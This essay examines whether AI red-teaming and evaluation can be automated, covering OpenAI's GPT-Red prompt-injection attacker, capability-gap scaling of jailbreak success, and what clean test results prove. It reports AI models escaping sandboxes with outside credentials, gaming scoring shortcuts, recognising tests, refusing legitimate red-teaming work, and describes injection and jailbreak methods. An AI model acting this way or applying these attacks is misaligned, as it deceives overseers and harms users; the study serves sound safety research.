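# Whether AI red-teaming and evaluation can be automated by the models being tested

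## What red-teaming and evaluation work consists of

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each new model before they release it. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Red-teaming is a more hostile kind of testing, in which the tester deliberately tries to make the system fail in order to find its faults before others do. The system under test is the target. Developers do most of this work themselves: according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company ran the majority of the evaluations in-house. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes alongside a new model.)

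AI models do a growing share of the testing. They write attacks, grade answers and sometimes run whole investigations. The testing model often comes from the same developer or model family as the target. How trustworthy the results are depends on which parts of the work the model did and what it has in common with the target.

Organisations do not agree on what counts as red-teaming. The US standards institute NIST defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in collaboration with the developer. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes it more narrowly as third-party evaluation of safety and security, and as one subset of a larger programme of testing. OpenAI uses the term for any structured exploration of a system's risks by people or by AI. When a developer sets one of its models to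 attack another, OpenAI would call that red-teaming, but CISA's wording would exclude it. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that a legal testing requirement based on the term would be wide open to interpretation. Automation also blurs the line between red-teaming and evaluation. A red-teamer traditionally shows that a failure can happen, while an evaluator counts how often it does, and an automated attacker that makes half a million attempts does both. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes this blurring and cites Anthropic's view of red-teaming as a qualitative first step towards automated, quantitative tests.

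### From hand-written attacks to attacker models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red-teaming from military war games through cybersecurity to AI. Testers of language models at first wrote their attacks by hand and missed some failures. In 2016, for example, Microsoft had to take down its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a second language model to write the attacks. This attacker model, a model that searches for inputs that make the target fail, produced half a million questions. The target chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive. When the researchers rewarded the attacker for each offensive reply, the attack success rate, here the share of questions that drew such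 a reply, rose above 40%. But the attacker had settled on one trick, and 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible". People also kept writing attacks by hand. Anthropic published 38,961 attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), and in 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest public exercise up to that time. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company was combining the two approaches by November 2024. Outside experts probed new models in fields such as natural science and regional politics, while GPT-4T brainstormed goals for a separately trained attacker, which earned one reward for succeeding and another for differing from its own past attacks.

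### Tests of capability, behaviour and safeguards

In a capability test, evaluators try to get the best performance they can from a model. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The result is most informative for vulnerabilities published after the model's training data ends, since the others may have been in that data.

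A behaviour test is used to see what a model does when it could misbehave and would benefit from doing so. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

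Safeguard tests examine the filters, refusals and monitors around a model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5's safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. UK AISI's expert red-teamers found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that defeats the safeguards across many requests. It worked across the malicious cybersecurity requests that OpenAI had supplied.

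Confusing these tests leads to wrong conclusions. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic has to decide for each test whether it wants to learn what the model can do or what a member of the public can get from it. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators covers claims about capability, claims about safeguards and comparisons between models, but a footnote leaves open how they should evaluate misaligned behaviour. This is the area where developers and researchers now rely on models to investigate.

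### One audit and its six tasks

Red-teaming and evaluation involve deciding what to look for, building a scenario, eliciting the behaviour, scoring the output, interpreting the scores, and reporting or signing off on a conclusion. In Petri, a tool in which one AI model interrogates another, an auditing agent (a model that plans and runs a whole investigation of a target's behaviour) builds the scenario and elicits the behaviour, and a judge model scores the output. People do most of the remaining work.

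Deciding what to look for starts with a seed instruction, a text that specifies the type of audit. Version 2.0 of Petri came with 181 of these. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) discarded 32 of them, some because they triggered content filters and some because they were irrelevant to the question, and drew 50 at random from the remaining 149. Developers make similar choices on a larger scale. At OpenAI, internal teams set the first priorities from what they know of the model, and outside experts then refine or widen them. Models can fill in detail once a team has chosen a goal, as GPT-4T did. Failures that nobody has imagined are harder to look for. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) likens the usual situation to "searching for a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles". Organisations' own routines narrow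 the search further. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), one red-teamer described a team whose fixed list of keywords limited the harms it could assess.

Next the auditor model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in most of the Petri experiments just described, invents a scenario to fit the seed instruction. When a scenario needs a more elaborate setup, people still build it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company to test whether they would sabotage safety research. Evaluators must also choose the harness, the set of tools, prompts and memory through which a model acts, and this choice can change the result. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity exercises when the harness condensed earlier steps and kept the relevant ones in the model's context.

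To elicit the behaviour, the auditor talks to the target, for at most 30 turns in these experiments. Normally it can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. An attacker model does only this part of the job, as do many people. Anthropic hires crowd workers through data-work platforms for adversarial testing, and Google DeepMind has specialist teams do manual red-teaming alongside its automated tests, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5 combined human and automated work, with the institute's experts using Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, to build the harness for their attack. Effort matters as much as skill here. In another UK AISI test, a tenfold increase in the amount of text that models could process improved their performance by up to 59%, and performance was still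 rising at the largest budget.

To score a test, a judge reads the transcript. In the experiments for *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, writing the probing messages and then scoring every turn of the conversations that followed. Anthropic uses a judge with a scale of 1 to 10 to audit its newest models, and cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that even careful readers cannot tell quite what its scores mean. In specialist fields, people still do much of the scoring. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends that cybersecurity experts judge whether what an AI agent built is dangerous. It also recommends scoring the request separately from the answer, so that refusing a legitimate request counts as a failure too. All three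 write for Scale AI, a contractor that sells red-teaming services, but a judge that looks only for harmful answers would indeed miss such refusals.

Evaluators then have to interpret the scores. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a human would need. Its estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the scoring, and without those passes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when high scores might lead its developer to block its release, and found that it did not. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found signs in 52% of the samples that the model recognised it was in an alignment test, which makes the good result harder to rely on.

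Evaluators have started to delegate this reading to models as well. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and three researchers from METR and another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the volume of records forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which the researchers said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

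Reporting and signing off remain with organisations, usually the developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists automated evaluations, red-teaming by outside experts, third-party assessments and uplift trials (experiments on how much a model helps people with a dangerous task) as evidence, but Anthropic makes the final determination itself. Outsiders do not always control their own reports either. METR (2026) needed OpenAI's communications and legal team to review and approve its post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said that it had fixed the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, but the UK AISI could not verify the final configuration, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word. OpenAI has since let in four outside groups. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo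 is one of them and is sending six people for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work.

### The circularity problem

A test is circular when the evaluator is the target itself, a related model, or a model that the target trained against. The evaluator may then be unable to detect the faults it should find.

In an early example by Perez and colleagues, the target was a chatbot made from DeepMind's Gopher model, the attacker was Gopher with a different prompt, and the classifier was a smaller Gopher. Suppose Gopher had learned from its training text to treat a certain slur as ordinary speech. The chatbot would use the slur, the attacker would have no particular tendency to steer towards it, and the classifier might label it harmless. If it did, the test would miss the problem because all three models shared the same fault. Two evaluators have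 correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same items more often than expected by chance, and a common origin is an obvious cause.

Perez and colleagues acknowledged that biases from the training data limit both the attacker and the classifier. They proposed generating hundreds of thousands of questions and lowering the threshold at which the classifier calls an answer harmful. Both remedies help with faults that the models detect weakly, but do little about faults they don't detect at all. The classifier did get some outside information from its training data, which consisted of conversations in which paid people tried to provoke a chatbot. A person can also check any of the 18,444 replies it flagged, so circularity does not invalidate the failures the test finds. It does make the results less reliable for the unflagged answers, about 96% of the total, which nobody is likely to read.

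### Ability, reliability and requirement

A task can resist automation because models lack the *ability* to do it well. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators in the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. OpenAI described a similar weakness in a 2024 announcement, saying that automated attackers tended either to repeat known tactics or to invent new ones that failed. OpenAI also reported there that a more capable model was better at brainstorming goals and judging success, so a task that needs a person this year may not need one next year.

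*Reliability* is a different obstacle. Models may do the task very well and still produce results that can't support the conclusions people want to draw from them. One cause is circularity. Another is evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere. Better models do not necessarily solve these problems. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A stronger auditing agent can write more convincing scenarios, but if it comes from the same family as the target, it may share the target's blind spots.

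The last obstacle is *requirement*, when a law, contract or customer demands that someone else vouch for the result. From January 1, 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent third-party compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Even a developer with a flawless auditing agent would still need an outside audit. Such a requirement determines who is responsible for the conclusion but may place few limits on who does the work, so an outside auditor could still delegate much of the reading and testing to models, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

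## AI models as attackers, compared with human red-teamers

Models have produced their most striking published results in eliciting failures. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 relied mostly on one trick. OpenAI's post *GPT‑Red* (July 15, 2026) describes a far more versatile attacker model of the same name. OpenAI tested it on scenarios from a public contest for human red-teamers and reports that it succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the humans.

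The contest was about prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material an AI system reads while it works, such as an email or a web page, to make the system obey them instead of its user. Researchers call this indirect injection, and call it direct when the attacker types the instructions into the conversation.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI used self-play, a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which an attacker and a group of defender models improve against each other. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the paper that accompanies the post, describes the steps.

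Each round starts from an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing code. The training system picks a defender to do the task, a point where outside material enters the work, and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender send a secret key to an outside server. The system also gives the attacker what a real adversary could plausibly know, typically the user's latest message and the original text of the file or search result that the attacker may alter.

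GPT-Red then drafts an attack and runs it against the defender through a tool. The tool returns the defender's actions and feedback from judge models, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to each piece of its output. GPT-Red can revise the attack and try again within a limited number of queries. Once it stops revising or runs out of time, it submits a final version, and the system discards the practice runs.

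Programs and judge models check whether the final version of the attack is valid. Invalid attacks receive no reward, because an attacker trained this way will readily learn to cheat, for example by rewriting parts of the defender's environment that no outsider could reach. If the attack is valid, the system inserts it at the chosen point and the defender continues. The attacker is rewarded if the harmful goal comes about, and the defender is rewarded for finishing the user's task and ignoring the planted instructions. The system then updates both models on the outcome and starts the next round.

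Like Perez and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. They avoided this by training it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that GPT-Red's predecessor had found against one model did not always work on the others, which suggests that it was finding weaknesses specific to each model. Training the attacker against defenders that did not improve gave worse results on models it had not trained against.

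Practice runs also matter a good deal. In a separate experiment, the team let an attacker with no special training query a defender a fixed number of times. The attacker either made all its attempts independently or made them in sequence, seeing each result before writing the next. With the same number of queries, the sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its lead was larger when more queries were allowed.

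Few organisations could repeat this, because GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. The team believes it is the largest documented safety training run.

### What the 84% and the 13% count

The human results in this comparison come from a late-2025 contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it with help from the UK AISI and several developers, including OpenAI. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack had to make the AI agent carry out a harmful action, and it usually also had to hide this from the user by leaving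 no sign of it in the agent's final reply.

OpenAI's 13% is hard to match to any figure in these results. Dziemian and colleagues define attack success rate as successful attacks divided by all attempts on a model. That rate was only 8.5% for even the most vulnerable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so 13% cannot be the participants' success rate per attempt against GPT-5.1. The paper also reports the share of scenarios in which at least one participant succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest share, 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), excluding four warm-up scenarios. GPT-5.1's share must have been higher, so 13% cannot be that figure either.

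OpenAI's post describes the result as GPT-Red "finding success on 84% of scenarios", while the paper says that GPT-Red reached the highest average attack success rate. In one of the paper's experiments, attack success rate means the share of test cases in which at least one attack worked, and in another it means the average over all attempts.

The most likely explanation is that the 13% is the share of existing human-written attacks that worked against GPT-5.1, and the 84% is the share of GPT-Red's replacements that did. According to the paper, Wallace and colleagues started from a dataset of scenarios with human-written attacks and had a model replace each attack with a new one. This explanation also fits their result that GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack. But according to the post, people proposed their attacks against GPT-5.1 itself, and the dataset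 that Dziemian and colleagues compiled from the contest includes human attacks written against all 13 models. If OpenAI reused those, many of the human attacks had been aimed at other models. Attacks also fail at random, and when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many did not work again.

So the 13% probably describes a typical recorded attack by a person. Together, the participants beat GPT-5.1 in more than 35% of the scenarios it faced. GPT-Red may well have beaten that figure too, but the gap between it and the whole group would be smaller than 84 to 13.

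### Whether the contest was a fair test of people

Being able to query the defender accounted for much of the difference. GPT-5.5 matched the humans when it had only one attack and could not test it first. It did much better once OpenAI let it practise on the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 at the same number of practice runs and also tended to do more of them, so training had improved both its skill and its persistence.

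People in the contest could also practise, because they saw how the model responded to each attempt and chose when to submit one for judging. But they divided their effort among 13 models whose names the organisers had hidden, and shared a prize pool of $40,000. GPT-5.1 joined only in the second of the two main waves and received fewer attempts than any other model. That probably put the human attackers at a disadvantage, because successes against every model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts.

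The participants were also a mixed group, since anyone could enter. Dziemian and colleagues say that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. The researchers found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across models and scenarios. Four of the five came from one person each, and the most successful worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A developer that hires expert red-teamers presumably wants people like those four. OpenAI has not reported how GPT-Red compares with them, given the same time and the same target.

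The test suited GPT-Red in other ways. Its training scenarios differed from the contest's but had the same structure, with one attacker, one place to insert text, and a preset goal. GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, attacks through images, and jailbreaks, which try to get a model to give help it should refuse. The target was also several versions older than the models GPT-Red had trained against. When the team replayed attacks from the training run, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. Against GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red's success rate on the contest scenarios was below 4%.

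Wallace and colleagues also caution in a footnote that the result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than human red-teamers, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it would not consider. The test did not measure the ability to find new scenarios, because the organisers had written them all. GPT-Red compares better with people at finding new classes of attack than the footnote implies. An early version came up with a prompt injection that imitates the target's own reasoning. The team believes this was new, though other researchers found it at about the same time. Participants in the contest also used attacks of this class, which had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. It is unclear whether people or the model found it first, but they found it separately.

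Two smaller experiments give a better idea of how GPT-Red performs in unfamiliar settings, though neither compared it with human attackers. In one, GPT-Red practised in a simulation and then attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. People had chosen these three goals and supplied the simulation. In the other experiment, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

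It is reasonable to believe that a model given practice runs now beats the typical human contestant when someone has already written the scenario and set the goal. GPT-5.5 did this without special training as an attacker, so the finding does not depend only on GPT-Red. I am much less confident about the size of the gap.

### The capability-gap curve

GPT-Red was developed from a model much more capable than its target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied how much such a difference in capability matters. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, with 29 different targets. The attackers used four published jailbreak methods that imitate human tactics such as role-play and persuasion. The researchers measured each method's attack success rate as the share of 50 harmful requests for which at least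 one of up to 25 attempts worked, and kept the best method's result for each pair.

More capable models turned out to be better attackers and harder targets. For any one target, success depended on the capability gap, the difference in general ability between attacker and target. The researchers measured ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to engineering. Raw differences in score would be misleading near the top of the scale, where going from 89% to 99% removes nearly all of a model's remaining errors. So they converted each score *s* to its logit, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), and defined the gap as the attacker's logit minus the target's. They then fitted a straight line for each target between the gap and the logit of the attack success rate. The median line across targets is:

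logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When attacker and target are equally able, the gap is zero and the logit of the success rate is −0.79, which corresponds to 31%. To forecast how human red-teamers will fare, Panfilov and colleagues assume that a person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. Working through the formula for that person gives these rates:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Attack success rate |
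|---|---|---|
| 62% | +1.69 | 89% |
| 85% | +0.44 | 49% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 99% | −2.42 | 0.7% |

A person who breaks a 62% model on nearly nine requests in ten would therefore break a 99% model on fewer than one in a hundred. Panfilov and colleagues infer that attackers of fixed ability, such as people, may become ineffective as models improve.

The curve has some support beyond the models used to fit it. A version fitted only to targets from the Qwen2.5 family also matched results for the most capable closed models from Google and OpenAI. The curve also kept its shape on a second set of harmful requests, although attacks succeeded more often on that set.

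I find the step from models to people much harder to accept. No people took part in the study. The forecast uses a multiple-choice score to place a hypothetical person on a line fitted to model attackers. Few red-teamers would get 89.8% on questions about law, physics and engineering, and it's not obvious that their success at tricking a chatbot depends on that score. The overall score may be a proxy for something else, because attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology than with those in science and engineering. Small differences at the top of the scale also matter a lot. A 95% model and a 99% model differ on four questions in a hundred, but on the curve this cuts the success rate from 11% to under 1%, so a modest number of faulty questions could greatly change the predicted rate.

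The 2025 contest comes closer to a direct test, since its attackers were people and its targets varied in ability. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and found only a weak negative correlation (−0.31) that was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more than raw ability. The contest makes me doubt that ability alone will protect future models from human attackers, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because it covered only thirteen models and tested prompt injection rather than the jailbreaks behind the curve.

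Panfilov and colleagues report that four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to break than their scores would suggest, which they attribute to heavy safety training. Later Llama models followed the general trend again. The researchers also warn that the curve may not hold for a model trained specifically to attack. GPT-Red, which had such training, started from GPT-5.5's weights and beat GPT-5.5 at the same number of practice runs, so their shared general ability cannot explain the difference.

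### People who use models to attack

The forecast assumes that a person's ability stays the same. This is roughly true of someone who types attacks by hand, but people who attack with the help of a capable model get better as the models improve. The UK AISI's experts, for example, used OpenAI's own coding agent when they broke GPT-5.5's safeguards.

People also supply some of what the curve measures as the attacking model's ability. The four methods in the study start from strategies that people devised, and one draws on a list of 40. Panfilov and colleagues note that some approaches discovered by people, such as spreading a harmful request over several turns, do not emerge naturally from automated attacks but work on many models once found. A person who thinks of a new approach can give it to a model to try thousands of times.

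*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) provides some earlier evidence relevant to such combinations. It analysed 214,271 attacks by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free platform owned by the researchers' company, Dreadnode, where people practise by trying to break protected AI systems. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge eventually solved it in 69.5% of cases, against 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Each case covers all of one user's attempts at one challenge. Only 5.2% of users automated any attempts.

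The comparison is flawed because users chose their own methods. People who can write a script to attack a chatbot probably know more about chatbots than those who can't, and they may be more determined. The way Mulla and colleagues sorted the sessions makes this worse. They first labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who gave up after three tries was counted as a manual failure. They later used a statistical classifier and two language models, and they acknowledge that some manual sessions were probably labelled as automated.

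Other biases favor manual attacks. Someone who can solve a challenge by hand in a couple of minutes has no reason to write a script, so manual attacks account for many of the easy wins. Users also automated more often on hard challenges, which should lower automation's overall success rate. Comparing the methods on the same challenge removes most of this effect, and automation still has the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. Only one or two users automated on some of them, so the individual figures mean little, but the direction is fairly consistent. This comparison doesn't account for differences between the users, and only an experiment that assigned people to one method or the other could settle how much those differences matter.

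The study doesn't show that people and automation work better together than automation alone. Users who relied on automation throughout solved 76.9% of their challenges, compared with 63.1% for those who mixed it with manual work. This gap doesn't show that the manual work did harm, because someone who fails by hand, writes a script and fails again counts as mixed, so the mixed group probably contains more of the difficult cases. Mulla and colleagues still recommend a combination, with people finding promising lines of attack and programs exploring the variations. Their data are consistent with that advice but provide little support for it.

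The study is also only partly about AI attackers. "Automated" here means that a program sent the requests, and that program could be a simple script working through a list. The results mostly reflect the number of attempts, which averaged 472.5 in automated sessions and 8 in manual ones. One automated session failed 613 times before it succeeded, and few people would have that much patience. Successful manual sessions were quicker, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones, partly because people solved the easy challenges by hand.

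I think the ability of human red-teamers isn't fixed when they have tools, and depends on which tools they can get. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that malicious users cannot exploit what it has learned. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that red-teamers outside the company have to attack OpenAI's newest models with something weaker. On the median curve, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds 31% of the time, and the rate drops quickly as the attacker falls behind. People with tools may keep pace with new models in general but still fall behind the particular model they need to test.

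### Attacker models that refuse the job

A capable model may also refuse to attack. Safety training teaches models to turn down harmful requests, and a request to write a jailbreak looks harmful even when it comes from a legitimate tester. Before they could measure anything, Panfilov and colleagues had to remove the safety training from 22 models by training them further on about 1,500 harmful examples. The models' general ability hardly changed, with no MMLU-Pro score moving by more than four percentage points. But many of the altered models then answered the harmful request themselves instead of trying to get the target to answer it, and they needed more training to stop.

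Dreadnode met the same obstacle in a later study of Llama Scout, an open model from Meta. It built an agent that takes a goal in plain language, picks the attack methods, runs them and scores the results. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, a single operator used the agent to run 674 attacks in about three hours, with an attack success rate of 85%. The article doesn't make clear whether the 85% is a share of attacks or of the 68 goals. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of the researchers, said that the model running the agent sometimes refused to put together legitimate red-teaming work because it thought the operator's aim was harmful. The team therefore used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both the attacker and the judge of its own attacks.

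The result shows little beyond how much work one person can now do. Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025, and a full assessment across all the agent's methods and types of harm would take days. Dreadnode did not formally compare the agent with expert humans. Dheekonda thinks skilled people are still better at long, subtle reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, new chains of exploits, and attacks on kinds of systems that have little history of being attacked.

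Dheekonda said that heavily safety-trained models decline most readily to write attacks in sensitive areas such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons. These are areas where a developer most needs to know whether its safeguards hold. When the attacker refuses, the target has no attack to fail against, and a careless tester could mistake the resulting low attack success rate for a good result.

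Developers can avoid the problem with their own models. OpenAI's experiment on practice runs used an internal "helpful-only" model, which does not refuse harmful requests. People who can download a model's weights can remove its safety training, as Panfilov and colleagues did. A tester with only ordinary access to the best commercial models can do neither, and may have to settle for whichever model does not refuse.

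A weak attacker model can make a target look much safer than it is. Earlier jailbreak studies often chose attackers such as Vicuna-13b because they had little safety training. Vicuna-13b scores about 25% on MMLU-Pro. Against a target that scores 62%, the median curve gives it a success rate of about 3%, compared with 31% for an attacker as capable as the target.

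## What a test that finds nothing proves

Even a strong attacker can miss a fault that rarely appears. Suppose a developer sends a model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, and the model refuses them all. A model that complies with one such request in a thousand would still have a 59% chance of refusing all 520.

If a model never fails in *n* independent trials, the rule of three bounds its failure rate at about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The bound comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of seeing no failures at a failure rate of *p*, to 5% and solving for *p*. For 520 prompts the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with that failure rate could pass the test and still comply with about 5,700 of a million similar requests.

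*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, applies this reasoning to AI safety tests. Kaur claims no new mathematics, since the underlying bound dates from 1983. The paper is useful for its arithmetic on tests that developers actually run.

Real tests usually prove less than the rule suggests because their trials aren't independent. Test authors tend to write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers to the same template, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. The prompts may also differ from what the model will meet in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another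 more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But ordinary users aren't attackers, and no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison.

### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but a developer or regulator usually wants to know how far the result should change their mind. For this they need to compare two possibilities. Let *q1* be the chance that one trial of the test elicits harm from an unsafe model, and *q0* the chance that it does so from a safe one. "Safe" here means an acceptable level of risk, so *q0* need not be zero. The likelihood ratio of a clean result over *n* independent trials is:

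[(1 − *q1*) / (1 − *q0*)]^*n*

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

In Kaur's main example, the unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.05%. The unsafe model's chance of passing all 520 prompts, divided by the safe model's, is (0.999 / 0.9995)^520, or 0.77. If the test finds no failures, someone who thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe would lower their probability that it is unsafe from 50% to 44%. The evidence is weak partly because the two failure rates are so close. But even if the safe model never failed, the ratio would be 0.59, which would lower the probability only to 37%.

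The same test is much more informative about common failures. If the unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts gives a ratio of 0.07, and the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to about 7%. Kaur uses this to argue against people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. The table assumes the safe model fails half as often as the unsafe one, and shows how many independent prompts a clean test needs to cut the odds by a given factor.

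| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Prompts to cut the odds tenfold | Prompts to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How much a test that finds nothing must lower the odds that a model is unsafe depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as a needless delay would need the test to cut those odds a hundredfold. The eight public test suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts, so some of them could do that for a failure that occurs on 1% of prompts. None has nearly enough prompts to do it for the rare, catastrophic failures that worry regulators most.

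A single observed failure is often stronger evidence than a clean result. If the unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and the safer one on 0.05%, one failure in 520 prompts raises the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 61%, a larger change than the drop a clean result produces. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, one failure in 520 is evidence for the safer model, since the unsafe one would be expected to fail about five times. A failure that testers can reproduce also establishes that the model is capable of the harmful output, a question no clean result can settle.

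Testers can get more evidence from the same number of prompts by using a stricter judge that also counts borderline answers as failures. This makes failures more common and so easier to test for. Perez and colleagues similarly suggested lowering their classifier's threshold. With either method, people then have to decide whether the borderline answers matter.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

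Using a skilled attacker is a better way to get more evidence, and the same formula applies. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If one campaign fails to break the model, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11, and the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If an unsafe model failed on 0.1% of the prompts in a fixed list and a safe one on 0.05%, the model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts in a row to provide as much evidence.

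This evidence is strong because the campaign breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and safe ones only 10% of the time. If it broke safe models 85% of the time, five failed campaigns together would give 2.92 bits of evidence, less than a single failed campaign gives when that rate is 10%. If it broke both kinds of model 90% of the time, a failed campaign would be no evidence. Safe models can break this often when the judge labels harmless answers as harmful, or when the attack exploits a trivial weakness that nearly every model has.

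An attack success rate on a vulnerable model estimates *q1* but gives no information about *q0*. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, which shows that it is good at breaking that model. To interpret GPT-Red's failure against a newer model, testers would also need to know how often it succeeds against models that are safe enough to release. Kaur acknowledges that this rate, *q0*, is hard to estimate because testers would first have to agree on which models are safe enough. The figures of 90%, 10% and 85% are invented for illustration, and Kaur doesn't estimate either rate for any real attacker.

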